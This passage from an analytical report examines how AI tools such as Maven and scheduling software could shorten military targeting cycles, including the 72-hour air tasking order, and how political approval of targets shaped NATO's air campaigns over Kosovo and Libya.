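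Maven collects data from military and commercial satellites and other sensors, and its vision algorithms mark images for an analyst to review. The analyst's findings go to the officers who choose targets, then to a firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. All of them work in the same system, which shows each user only what their role and clearance allow. Without Maven, staff collect the data, seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand. Some of the time saved must therefore come from ordinary workflow software that moves requests and approvals between staff, and only part from AI that recognises vehicles.

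The published evidence on mistakes is anecdotal. Probasco left out operational details because US forces were using the system, but she reports that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse when the weather changed, and that operators switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. Cogbill said that the corps retests the algorithms every 90 days, sends them back to the companies for changes and keeps a person in the loop "if the AI starts to stray", according to MeriTalk (2024). These precautions are sensible, but we can't tell from them how often the system marks the wrong object, or how often the person catches the mistake.

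### Twenty people and 1,000 decisions

In Probasco's best-known comparison, the corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and she says it is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The comparison shows a hundredfold reduction in the people needed for the same work. Since the performance was the same, it doesn't show that targeting became faster or that the corps handled more targets.

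The figure is rough even as a comparison of staffing. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps was running exercises. Probasco doesn't publish the measure of performance, and it is unclear whether the 20 include the company engineers who worked alongside soldiers. If the true number were 200, the saving would still be tenfold, a large change for a headquarters.

In August 2024, Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped firing units would one day make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour. This is a goal for throughput, and it counts decisions to dismiss a target, so it doesn't mean 1,000 strikes. The Army Times article also quotes it as the "ultimate goal", although the headline alone might suggest that the system could nearly achieve it.

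At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Twenty people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, if all of them had the authority to decide and did nothing else. A single commander who had to approve every target would still have 3.6 seconds for each one, however large the team was.

### The latest exercises

Recent public accounts of Scarlet Dragon contain little information about speed. In December 2025, rocket launcher crews received targets through Maven while practising quick moves on and off transport aircraft, but the Department of War's account includes no times. In that account, Lieutenant General Greg Anderson, the corps' commander, said the exercises and a new innovation centre were making the corps "more lethal at the tactical and operational levels of war". Nearly all the activities in the account are tactical. The September 2026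 exercise also focused on tactical work, testing drone-detection sensors at company, battalion and brigade level, according to Defense Daily's *Scarlet Dragon 26.3*.

The spring 2026 exercise came closer to the operational level, because soldiers had to plan how to sustain combat for more than 14 days. Its details are classified, but officers discussed some of the problems in Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). Major Brandon Rose of the corps' operations and plans staff said they had found several faults in moving data to and from TITAN. A stand-in for that system had processed the satellite images at Yuma almost six years earlier.

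Supply data were a bigger obstacle to planning. Reports pass from the smallest units up through each headquarters, and by the time they reach the corps they can be inaccurate and 18 to 24 hours old. A corps that can pass a target in under a minute may therefore be planning the next two weeks from yesterday's supply figures. Officers are looking at whether companies could send their reports to Maven from encrypted devices, which would shorten the delay but would not correct inaccurate counts.

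## Why does an air tasking order take 72 hours, and can AI shorten it?

The timing of an air tasking order is easier to study than that of most operational decisions, because the US military publishes a timetable for it. Each order covers one day of flying and often hundreds of targets. Staff at an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, begin work on it about 72 hours before that day starts. The US Air Force doctrine document *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) describes this tasking cycle as the way most air planning moves from the operational level to the tactical.

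An air operations centre issues a new order every 24 hours, so it has to work on several at once. *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), the U.S. Air Force manual for these centres, puts the number in progress at five. Staff might be setting the aims for Friday's flying, choosing Thursday's targets and writing Wednesday's order while crews fly Tuesday's and analysts assess Monday's. The 72 hours are the time each order takes, and are a poor guide to how many orders the centre issues. Halving that time would let each day's flying reflect newer information, but it wouldn't add flights, because those depend on the number of aircraft and crews.

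*Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the 72-hour timetable to the Vietnam War. Joint doctrine reaffirmed it in 2018, and the U.S. Air Force did so in its 2024 manual. Commanders can change the timetable, and according to Air Force doctrine the process usually takes 44 to 96 hours, depending on the theatre.

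### One target's path through the cycle

Suppose analysts know of a fuel depot that supplies an enemy's tanks. Under the joint timetable, it would go through the following stages, with hours counted back from the start of the flying day.

**Guidance, 72 to 60 hours.** The commander of the whole operation says what the day's flying should achieve. Strategists at the air operations centre turn this into an air operations directive, which might rank fuel supplies just below air defences, but nobody has chosen the depot as a target yet.

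**Target development, 60 to 36 hours.** The land, sea and air headquarters nominate targets that serve the directive, and one of them proposes the depot. Staff merge the nominations into a single ranked list, the joint integrated prioritized target list. The air commander or a joint board approves it.

**Weaponeering and allocation, 48 to 18 hours.** This stage begins while the target list is still in draft. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon for the effect the commander wants. For example, closing the depot for a few days may take fewer bombs than destroying it. Allocation means assigning the aircraft. Planners might give the depot two fighters, a jamming aircraft and a share of a tanker. They record these assignments in the master air attack plan, which is due about 24 hours before the flying day.

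**Order production, 18 to 12 hours.** Staff turn the plan into instructions that crews can follow. The air tasking order gives the depot mission its number, call signs, radio frequencies, time over the target and refuelling point. It goes out with the special instructions, which cover procedures, and the airspace control order, which sets out corridors and restricted areas.

**Unit preparation, 12 to 0 hours.** The squadrons receive the order, plan their missions in detail and get the aircraft ready. The joint cycle has no separate document for this stage.

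**Execution and assessment.** The crews may strike the depot at any time in the 24-hour flying day, which runs from 72 to 96 hours after the cycle began. They then file mission reports, which analysts combine with imagery and other intelligence in a battle damage assessment. If fuel is still flowing, someone can nominate the depot again.

### What takes the time

Much of the work is matching aircraft and weapons to targets. The weapon has to suit the target, and the aircraft has to be able to carry it and survive the local air defences. The aircraft also needs a qualified crew and possibly an escort, a jammer and a rescue team on call. All these aircraft need aerial refuelling and radio frequencies. Planners often can't find a good match for every target, so they go back and try again. If they replace the fighters assigned to strike a depot with a pair based farther away, the new pair may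 need a tanker already assigned to another mission, which then has to change too.

Planners also spend hours finding out which aircraft and weapons are available. They can't know in advance exactly which aircraft will be fit to fly, so squadrons usually promise a set number of flights a day with a general-purpose weapon load. If a target needs a different load, planners must contact the squadron and may have to give the target to another unit.

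Staff have mostly kept the target list in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Secrecy rules and poor communications often prevent headquarters from working on one shared copy, so people edit separate versions and reconcile them later, which is slow and dangerous. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb the building anyway.

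Meetings also take time. In 2005, Air Force majors Conner, Lambertson and Roberson could find no complete step-by-step timeline of the process, so they built one from interviews and a 920-page tactics manual for their paper *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*. In their timeline, ten hours pass between when nominations are merged and when the commander approves the list. Reviews and meetings take five of those hours, including one for a legal check, and preparing for the meetings takes the other five.

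Conner and colleagues called the process "cumbersome and needlessly repetitive" and proposed replacing the legal review and two meetings of targeting staff with a single meeting. In their timeline, the review and two meetings take five hours, including preparation. A single meeting would take two hours, including one hour of preparation, so the centre could save three hours without new software.

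Their study is old, and its times come from notional figures in the manual. Some of its milestones also differ from the joint timetable by a few hours. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compared the study with the 2024 manual and found that the main elements and the overall timeline had changed little.

Overlapping orders also create queues. When Conner and colleagues modelled five orders at once for a war with 600 flights a day, two teams at times needed twice as many people as they had. A late directive makes this worse, because the people developing targets can't start properly without it, and each later step may then be delayed.

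U.S. Air Force doctrine calls the cycle's length a direct consequence of physical constraints, such as the time needed to prepare aircraft, plan missions and fly from distant bases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco instead blame the complexity of the planning and the limits of the tools. The timetable mostly supports their explanation, since the centre uses 60 of the 72 hours, leaving the squadrons 12.

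The doctrine's point about distance still holds for some long-range aircraft, which take off before the centre has published the order that covers their strikes. According to the doctrine, most other components, such as the land and naval forces, plan on cycles of about 72 to 96 hours. A faster air cycle might still have to wait for their nominations.

### Why dynamic targeting can't replace the cycle

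Deliberate targeting strikes targets planned through this cycle. Dynamic targeting handles those that emerge too late for it, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. Aircraft can hit a dynamic target within minutes of the information arriving, using the same six steps of the kill chain. According to the U.S. Air Force, people wrongly believe that every request for an air strike has to arrive 72 to 96 hours in advance.

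They can do so because commanders hold a few aircraft on alert or in the air without a fixed target. The number of these aircraft limits how many targets they can hit. If ten aircraft can each hit two targets, they can hit 20 before rearming, and none of the ten is available for a planned strike in the meantime.

Commanders may also change their minds about targets that have been on file for weeks. In March and April 2003, one of the two CSET authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had just become priorities. Franks wanted to put them into the next day's order, or the one after, in place of targets that now mattered less.

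This is one witness's memory, published 23 years later, and it doesn't show how often the delay affected the campaign, but the timetable makes it believable. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day, so a target added at the last moment waits 36 to 60 hours for its strike. A target that just misses the lock goes into the following day's order and waits 60 to 84 hours.

Analysts had already studied Franks's targets, but there were too many for the alert aircraft, so the delay came largely from rearranging the rest of the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the current process can handle some late changes, but that dozens at 24 to 48 hours' notice are difficult because each one affects other aircraft and tankers.

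Major General Thomas Deale, then director of operations at Air Combat Command, suggested in 2016 that strike aircraft take off with only a general destination and receive their targets from the operations centre late in the flight. In remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called the 72-hour schedule "archaic" and compared it to broadcast television in an age of on-demand viewing.

His idea would extend dynamic targeting to far more aircraft. But someone still has to choose the bombs before take-off, and a load that suits a fuel depot may be useless against a deep bunker. Staff would also have to check for civilians near a newly chosen target while the aircraft was in the air, unless they had done so beforehand.

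### Attempts to speed it up with software

The Air Force has been trying to modernise this work for more than 25 years. Lockheed Martin developed the Theater Battle Management Core System in the late 1990s to replace an older planning system, and the centre for the Middle East received it in 2000–2001. Conner and colleagues still considered it immature in 2005, but it remains the standard tool for producing the air tasking order, special instructions and airspace control order.

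The Air Force planned to modernise the operations centres with a large upgrade called 10.2. It cancelled Northrop Grumman's contract for the upgrade in 2017, when the project was years late and its estimated cost had roughly doubled. It then gave much of the work to Kessel Run, its own software unit. The version in service is still 10.1, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, and the Air Force now calls the upgrades Block 20.

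Kessel Run is best known for an early tool for planning tanker flights, which replaced a whiteboard at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. By most accounts the tool took hours off a daily job, but tanker planning is only one part of allocation. The unit's main product since then has been the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), which brings together refuelling, fighter and bomber movements, and targeting options in a website-like interface. The centre at Al Udeid was the first to plan and carry out a master air attack plan with it, according to Defense Daily's *AFRL Seeks Significant Reduction in Air Tasking Order Planning Time*.

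None of these accounts includes a figure for how much time KRADOS saved. Planners may well finish some tasks earlier than they used to, but the Air Force kept the same timetable in its 2024 manual, which came out after KRADOS went into use.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's Fight Tonight programme combines AI with interactive gaming so that planners can work out an air plan with the software. The laboratory believes this could cut planning time drastically, but it was still asking companies for ideas when Defense Daily reported on the programme, so there was no reduction to measure.

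Kessel Run announced a "next-generation" operations centre in February 2026. It wants AI that speeds up decisions and cloud-based software that combines data from several sources and resists cyberattack. The published schedule called for a draft request for proposals in August 2026, a final one in November and a contract in June 2027. The Air Force will also have to connect the new software to the older systems in its 21 operations centres. Any reduction in planning time from this programme is therefore some way off.

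### Where CSET expects AI to help

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked for work in the air tasking cycle that an AI decision support system could take over. The gains they describe are projections, because the system they propose doesn't exist. They found seven Air Force tools that help with parts of the job, from crew scheduling to airlift planning. As far as they could tell, only KRADOS runs in real operations centres on live data, and none of the seven manages the whole cycle with AI.

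| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What AI might do | Expected time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Outside the study | None estimated |
| Target development | 60–36 | Keep one current set of target data and make slides from it | Significant, but no figure |
| Weaponeering | 48–18, shared with allocation | Gather data on weapons, aircraft and crews; people still choose | Faster coordination, but no figure |
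| Allocation | 48–18, shared with weaponeering | Draft the schedule in minutes | From 12–18 hours to perhaps a few |
| Order production | 18–12 | Write the orders, with versions for allies | From 6 hours to the time needed for review |
| Unit preparation | 12–0 | Not assessed | None estimated |
| Execution and assessment | From 0 | Speed up damage and mission reports | None estimated |

The strongest case for using AI to shorten the cycle is in order production. By this stage, people have already made the main choices, and most of the remaining work is entering call signs, frequencies and refuelling times in a rigid format. Computers are good at this sort of work, and software already does part of it.

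For allocation, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco rely on a comparison with FedEx, UPS and Amazon, which use algorithms to assign parcels to vehicles and to revise the schedule when an urgent parcel arrives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard this as mathematically similar to an air force's problem of getting weapons from bases to targets with a limited fleet.

The comparison with parcel delivery is useful but slightly overstates how well the software would work in war. Losing one tanker aircraft can cancel several strikes, whereas a parcel van can usually finish its round when another van breaks down. Enemy fire may also close a route without warning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that the military would need to do significant development work to adapt commercial tools, and they allow a few hours for people to review and revise a schedule that the software produces in minutes.

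Their evidence for target development is weaker. They expect the Air Force to repeat the gains an Army corps made with Maven, but the best-known gain was in staffing, so we can't infer from it how many of the 24 hours AI would save. Aircraft also need far more coordination than artillery, although most of that comes in later stages.

In weaponeering, they don't expect AI to choose weapons and plan missions reliably without experienced people. Software could spare those people a lot of phone calls by showing them what each squadron has available.

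### Why data are the main obstacle

To schedule aircraft, software needs current data on what each one can do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that needs four long-range cruise missiles. The system finds a squadron with two free F-35 fighters, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two free pilots. The pilots must also be qualified to use that missile, and if no one has entered their qualifications into the system, a planner has to call the squadron and ask.

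The military has data on its aircraft, crews, weapons and fuel, but squadrons and ground crews keep it in their own files and often treat it as routine administration. An AI scheduler would need the data to be complete, nearly up to date and in one place. Delivery companies built such databases before their scheduling software could work well. This is why Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger problem than writing the software.

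The obstacle is mainly bureaucratic. Units reasonably worry that outsiders will misread their data or find mistakes in it. In a review 20 years ago, the Pentagon promised to improve data sharing. It has since made good progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of its own forces, but much less in sharing data on trucks, ammunition and pilots' qualifications. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to open up its data.

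The study's other example, supplying ammunition to Army artillery, has the same problem. Maven already holds the targets that units plan to hit, so in principle it could keep a draft ammunition order up to date. But it would need accurate stock reports, which Scarlet Dragon's planners had trouble getting.

### What could go wrong

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list several risks. People who hand mental work to software may get worse at thinking critically and may trust its output too much (automation bias). They may also stop cross-checking information because they assume the system has done it. The software can fail if its data are incomplete, if an enemy has tampered with them, or if conditions differ from those in its training, and it can report high confidence when it is wrong.

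A shared database would change the kind of mistake staff have to look for. Today, two headquarters with different spreadsheets may notice that they disagree about a building. If both use the same database and the entry is wrong, they will share the error, and someone will have to check the entry against another source to find it.

Once a schedule takes minutes to produce, leaders may also expect the judgements around it to take minutes, and cut the time or staff for making them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that this could reduce human control and leave a force unable to cope when the system fails. To limit the risks, they suggest well-designed displays, operator training, continuous testing and narrow tasks for language models, such as preparing versions of an order for allies.

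### Which hours could software remove?

The 72 hours divide roughly into three parts. For the first 36, people mainly set aims and choose targets, though planners also tidy data and begin choosing weapons before the target list is final. For the next 24, they match aircraft to the targets and write the order. The squadrons get the last 12.

Most of the computation falls in the middle 24 hours of the cycle. Suppose software drafts the schedule, and planners take three hours to review it and two more, as in the 2005 timeline, for a final check of the order. Those 24 hours become five, and the whole cycle takes about 53. This is optimistic, because experienced people would still need some of the saved time for weapons planning. Even so, 53 hours is already within the 44-to-96-hour range that the Air Force described as usual in 2016.

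To shorten the cycle much further, the centre would have to cut into the first 36 hours. Software could prepare the slides and merge the nominations, which together take about seven hours in the 2005 timeline. But software can't decide for a commander whether fuel matters more than air defences, and a legal review is only useful if the lawyer has time to think. In a coalition, allies may also need time to decide whether to refuse a target.

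The final 12 hours involve the most physical work. Ground crews load weapons and fuel, and aircrews study the route. Air Force rules normally require aircrews to have 12 hours of rest before flying duty. Crews can rest while others plan, so this doesn't add 12 hours to the cycle, but it limits how many crews a squadron has available for a late change.

For a commander in Franks's position, the total time matters less than how late he can change the target list. His targets had already been through most of target development. If planners could rebuild the schedule and the order in five hours, they could accept such targets until about 17 hours before the flying day, instead of 36. A couple of dozen known targets could then wait 17 to 41 hours, as long as the squadrons had the right weapons and qualified crews, and planners could check this without phoning each squadron.

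## How did political approval of targets slow the air campaigns over Kosovo and Libya?

Someone has to approve a target before planners can put it into an air tasking order. In a coalition, several governments may have to approve it as well as a general. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, political leaders reviewed many targets one by one. In Libya in 2011, they approved a plan and rules of engagement and left individual targets to a military commander, but kept the right to withhold their own countries' aircraft.

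### Kosovo's phased plan

In 1998, Yugoslav and Serbian forces under President Slobodan Milosevic were fighting ethnic Albanian separatists in the province of Kosovo and driving civilians from their homes. NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia. Its governing body, the North Atlantic Council, decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The council authorised activation orders for air strikes on 13 October 1998, according to *Doctrines and Strategies of the Alliance*. The bombing began 162 days later, on 24 March 1999, after peace talks in France failed. Faster staff work would have saved little of that time, because the allies were using the threat to bargain.

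The plan had three phases. Aircraft would first attack air defences, then military targets in Kosovo and southern Serbia, and finally targets across Yugoslavia, including the capital, Belgrade. Governments could therefore agree to start the campaign without agreeing how far it would go.

NATO moved to the second phase within days. On 21 April it struck the Belgrade building that housed Milosevic's party offices. *NATO strategy*, an online history of the campaign, describes this as the apparent start of phase three, although NATO at first denied it. The council never formally approved that phase. The allies let Secretary General Javier Solana widen the range of targets under phase two, which spared reluctant governments a vote.

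The allies had expected a short campaign. They approved only about 50 targets beforehand, mostly air defences, and thought aircraft would hit them all within two days, according to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001). None was in central Belgrade. Planners had data on far more targets, but the allies would agree only to limited action, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* explains.

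NATO had planned for only a few days of bombing over Kosovo, so it had no smooth way to develop and review new targets until late April 1999, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Lambeth, 2001). Staff rushed to find targets that politicians would approve quickly, with little strategy connecting them.

### How a target went up the chain

If analysts proposed bombing a bridge, they would prepare a file showing what the bridge carried, which weapon would destroy it and how many civilians might die. The commanding general would review the file first. If the bridge was politically sensitive or the expected harm was high, the file would then go to higher authorities, who might include the US president and defence secretary, the council and some of the other allied governments.

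Not every NATO government approved every target. Britain and France, which flew many of the strikes, had more say than members that sent no aircraft. The French president, Jacques Chirac, later claimed credit for sparing the bridges that were still standing in Belgrade.

This review often added two weeks, according to GAO. Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 (64 per cent) also needed approval from someone above him. More than 150 still lacked that approval when the war ended. Later in the campaign, the general was allowed to approve mobile targets himself, as well as fixed targets where he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

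Approvals also came at irregular intervals. In one case, planners who wanted to stop production at an oil refinery submitted several targets within it but got permission for only some, so the strike didn't shut the refinery down. At other times, leaders withdrew approval while aircraft were on their way.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, writes in his memoir *Waging Modern War* (2001) that he spent much of the Kosovo campaign on the telephone and in video conferences, seeking agreement from Washington and allied governments. He counted alliance cohesion among his measures of success, alongside avoiding aircraft losses, hurting Serb forces and limiting civilian harm. By that standard, striking a target that split the allies could do more harm than good.

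### What NATO's council delegated in Libya

In February 2011, Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, and his forces attacked rebel-held towns. On 17 March, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. A US-led coalition began bombing two days later, and NATO took over the whole operation on 31 March.

NATO's political leaders moved quickly over Libya. The supreme commander submitted an operation plan on 27 March 2011 and the council approved it the same day, according to Norway's official inquiry, Libya-utvalget's *Evaluering av norsk deltakelse i Libya-operasjonene i 2011*. The council approved the rules of engagement on 30 March. A headquarters in Naples wrote the more detailed plan.

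The task force commander, Lieutenant General Charles Bouchard of Canada, approved each planned target (Phinney, 2014, *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector*), and the council did not review them individually. But the council had told him that strikes must cause no civilian casualties, a strict limit that ruled out many targets without discussion in Brussels. It also set the conditions for success and, according to NATO, decided to end the operation.

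For targets that emerged during a mission, officers used a line on the map called a restricted fire line. Aircrews could attack anything the rules of engagement allowed on one side of the line, but had to ask the air headquarters before attacking on the other. This let commanders delegate decisions except where the risk to civilians was higher.

### Red cards and caveats

Governments controlled their own forces through caveats and red cards. A caveat is a standing limit that a government announces in advance, such as a ban on bombing. A red card allows a government's officer at the headquarters to refuse its forces' part in a particular strike. In either case, the commander can still give the target to another country's aircraft.

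Denmark's red card holder, initially a lieutenant colonel, could cancel any Danish mission at any time if he thought it fell outside the Danish or UN mandate, according to a chapter on the smaller European air forces in *Precision and Purpose* (Mueller, 2015). He and a legal adviser checked every preplanned target for Danish aircraft, and he was in the operations room whenever those aircraft were flying.

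At first, the Danish red card holder saw a target only after the coalition had approved it and assigned it to Danish jets. After NATO took command, red card holders joined the working group that developed targets, so they could object before anyone had planned a mission. Phinney writes that the country due to strike a target had normally settled its questions by the time the commander approved it. National review therefore ran alongside the staff work instead of after it.

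Norway also wanted officers in positions where they could stop a mission. It tried to avoid caveats, which can make planning difficult for a commander with few aircraft. Libya-utvalget explains that governments normally state any caveats in the message that transfers command of their forces.

NATO members could let the Libya operation go ahead without joining in the bombing. All 28 provided staff, but only 12 sent aircraft or other air assets, and eight bombed: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. Dutch F-16s patrolled the no-fly zone without permission to bomb ground targets. Spain and Turkey also sent aircraft but did not bomb. Germany, which had abstained in the Security Council vote, stayed out of the air campaign.

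Delegation didn't settle every argument. Early on, NATO left a rocket battery outside the city of Misrata alone because it wasn't firing at civilians. The air commander, Lieutenant General Ralph Jodice, said it took "a few weeks to work through that", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Divining Intent Over Libya in Unified Protector*. Even a perfect file on the battery would not have settled whether protecting civilians meant destroying weapons that might be used against them later.

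### Did political review prolong the war over Kosovo?

Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air war over Kosovo, thought political limits on targets had slowed the campaign. He told a US Senate committee in October 1999 that he would have struck Belgrade's power supply, the Danube bridges and several headquarters on the first night. GAO interviewed more than 50 officers, many of whom agreed that the restrictions had lengthened the campaign. Some senior officials estimated that it took two to three times as long as it would have without them, which implies that the 78-day campaign could have ended in 26 to 39 days.

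The two-week review alone can't account for the 39 to 52 extra days, because a constant delay adds two weeks only once. If staff send up ten targets a day and each comes back approved after 14 days, the commander has nothing new to strike for the first two weeks. After that he gets ten targets a day, just as he would without a review.

The bigger problem was how few targets the process produced. Officials told GAO that it could not supply enough in time for the available aircraft. Approvals came irregularly, some never came, and the allies had ruled out much of what Short wanted to hit. If the officers were right about the extra weeks, most of them must therefore have come from the limits on what NATO could strike and how hard, rather than from the time spent reviewing each target.

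Even that is uncertain, because Short's plan might have persuaded Milosevic to give in quickly or hardened his position. Lambeth thinks the bombing was decisive but also mentions Russia's withdrawal of support, Milosevic's indictment for war crimes and the prospect of a ground invasion, all of which came late in the war. He also blames some of the trouble on bad weather, an adaptable enemy and disputes among senior US commanders. Faster approval in Brussels would not have changed any of these.

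According to Brookings (2016), NATO lost the opening phase and Kosovo's Albanians suffered for the slow start. Serb forces expelled hundreds of thousands of people during the bombing. But a quicker review of targets would have done little to stop the units responsible, because NATO pilots, who at first had to stay above 15,000 feet, struggled to find them. The units hid their tanks and sent a few men in a single vehicle to terrorise a village.

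Libya offers a rough comparison.

| | Kosovo, 1999 | Libya under NATO, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 78 days | About 7 months |
| Sorties (flights by one aircraft) | 38,000 | 26,500 |
| Sorties per day | About 490 | About 120 |
| Allies sending aircraft | 13 of 19 | 12 of 28 |
| Approval of fixed targets | Higher review for 64% of those the general approved | Task force commander |
| National control | Some governments could hold up a target | Each government could withhold its own forces |

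The Libyan campaign lasted nearly three times as long as the one over Kosovo, despite far less political review of individual targets. NATO had fewer aircraft over a much larger country, and the outcome depended on rebels who needed months to organise, so the longer campaign doesn't show that delegation slowed it down. Political approval is only one of many things that determine how long an air campaign lasts.

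Some delays in Libya also came purely from staff work. The air headquarters never got more than 75 per cent of the people it asked for, according to Phinney, and at first it lacked the intelligence specialists to prepare target files and estimate civilian harm. Its staff were split between Turkey and Italy. Officers in Italy once postponed a strike, but a reporting cell in Turkey missed the change and recorded the target as hit. NATO then announced the strike to the press, revealing the target. Software that kept a single up-to-date list could have prevented this.

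### Did the review hold the alliance together and protect civilians?

The argument for the Kosovo review is that there might have been no campaign without it. GAO reports that some senior US officials doubted the bombing would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months. In one NATO member's coalition government, some parties opposed continuing the bombing and threatened to leave if NATO sent in ground forces. American support was also fragile. On 28 April, a resolution authorising the air war failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 vote.

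The alliance did stay united. The foreword to a study by Colonel Lamb, published by the US Air Force's university, counts this among the campaign's most notable achievements. GAO says the restrictions were "perhaps" the reason, and its caution is fair because the allies also had their reputation at stake once the bombing had started. GAO's explanation is stronger for the early weeks, when governments were least committed, than for the targets still awaiting approval in June, after more than two months of war.

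Political approval of targets had a mixed record in preventing civilian harm. Leaders cancelled some strikes because they feared too many deaths, and nobody can count the lives this saved. Lambeth describes a dozen highly publicised incidents in the Kosovo campaign in which NATO accidentally killed civilians. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in some 90 incidents. Many of the mistakes occurred when crews misidentified vehicles or a bomb lost its guidance, which no review of fixed targets could have prevented.

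The worst failure of the review came on the night of 7 May, when a US B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress in July that analysts had used an unreliable method to locate the building from street addresses. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. China did not accept that the strike was an accident.

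The target had passed several levels of review, but the reviewers relied on the same databases, so each check repeated the first. The US also assigned its B-2 missions separately from NATO's, which reduced the chance that an ally would notice the error.

A long review can therefore still miss a basic error. The mistake also delayed the campaign, because NATO largely avoided central Belgrade for more than a week afterwards. One person with current information, such as a diplomat who had visited the embassy, would have helped more than another approval.

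### Why software speeds up the file more than the consent

Approval time is mainly spent preparing the target file and getting an answer. Tools like Maven can shorten the preparation. Software could also produce the file in the format each government wants and show officers which office is holding up a request.

If a target file takes two days to prepare and two weeks to approve, cutting the preparation to an hour shortens the total by only about 12 per cent. By the end of the Kosovo campaign, faster preparation would mostly have added to the 150 targets already waiting for approval.

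Some of the approval time may also have gone to staff work. An official who asks how many people live near a bridge might wait days for an answer that software could supply in minutes. GAO does not break down the two weeks, so the share that software could remove is unknown.

Approval also depended on concerns outside the target file. Allied governments worried about punishing Yugoslav civilians, turning their own voters against the war and paying to rebuild what they had bombed. One new member feared that Yugoslavia would retaliate against a minority there with ethnic ties to its own people. So two governments could agree on every fact about a bridge, including that nobody would be on it, and still disagree about whether to destroy it.

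Governments can decide quickly when they already agree. Denmark's parliament voted unanimously to join the Libyan operation shortly after midnight on 19 March 2011, less than two days after the UN resolution, and Danish jets flew their first mission on 20 March. Party leaders had discussed a possible contribution beforehand, and Mueller's volume describes military preparations going on alongside the political process. The Danes saved time without AI by settling their main disagreements before the question formally arose.

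### Can a red card survive machine-speed targeting?

A red card holder, who can refuse a target on their country's behalf, needs time to review the proposed target, the intelligence behind it and the legal basis. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 guest commentary by Burak Oktenli, argues that AI could remove that time. If the targeting cycle shrinks to seconds, Oktenli warns, there may be no point at which a national representative can step in. Each country would formally keep its right to refuse, but he says NATO's current standards do not explain how it would exercise that right.

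AI could leave too little time for political approval of a strike, but the risk depends on the type of target. Software may produce a file on a planned target in seconds, but aircraft still have to fly there. Danish jets flying from Sicily needed roughly 40 minutes to reach Tripoli, and their red card holder could cancel the mission on the way. There is much less time to cancel a strike when the target appears while armed aircraft are already overhead, and there might be none if an automated launcher fires as soon as software matches it to a target.

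A red card covers only the holder's own forces, which limits the number of targets each holder has to check. Over Libya, Denmark usually flew eight sorties a day and dropped 923 bombs during the campaign, about four a day. Even if the alliance were generating 1,000 targets a day, Denmark's officer would have to check only the few assigned to Danish jets.

This protection disappears when a country contributes something other than aircraft. If its radar feeds a shared targeting system, its data may contribute to hundreds of strikes by other countries that its red card holder may never see. RUSI asks whose standard would apply if a British, French or German unit contributed to such a system. A government could withhold its data altogether, but that is a much blunter choice than refusing one strike.

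Oktenli proposes fixing authority and checking the data at a point that allies can inspect before an operation. He draws this model from one of two recent US operations against Iran. Governments could apply it by approving categories of target in advance. For example, they might allow strikes on any air defence radar that is transmitting and more than a kilometre from the nearest house, and require a person to review everything else. NATO has already used simpler versions of this, with the 20-casualty threshold over Kosovo and the restricted fire line in Libya.

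Caveats suit this approach because governments write them down beforehand. If a country forbids its aircraft to bomb inside cities, scheduling software can avoid assigning them such targets, and nobody has to play a red card. Red cards are for cases the written rules don't cover, so software can't replace them in the same way.

Advance approval also depends on putting each target in the right category. A rule that allowed strikes on arms procurement offices would have allowed the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the people who approved that strike thought the building was such an office. Another rule could block a strike unless a second source had confirmed the building's current use in, for example, the previous 30 days. That would slow some attacks, and commanders would probably press for exceptions when a target was about to move.

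Governments would also have to decide what happens when a red card holder doesn't answer. If silence counts as approval, the strike goes ahead on time, but a busy officer loses the veto. If it counts as refusal, the country keeps control of its forces, but the commander may start giving urgent targets to allies who answer faster.

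## Is AI speeding up campaign planning and strategic choice, and merging the levels of war?

Above the tactical level, headquarters approve targets and plan whole campaigns, and governments decide what those campaigns are for. Both rely on staff who read intelligence, draft courses of action, compare them and test some of them in simulations. AI tools now exist for all of these jobs, but the measured time savings are mostly in small tasks.

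### Reading and reporting

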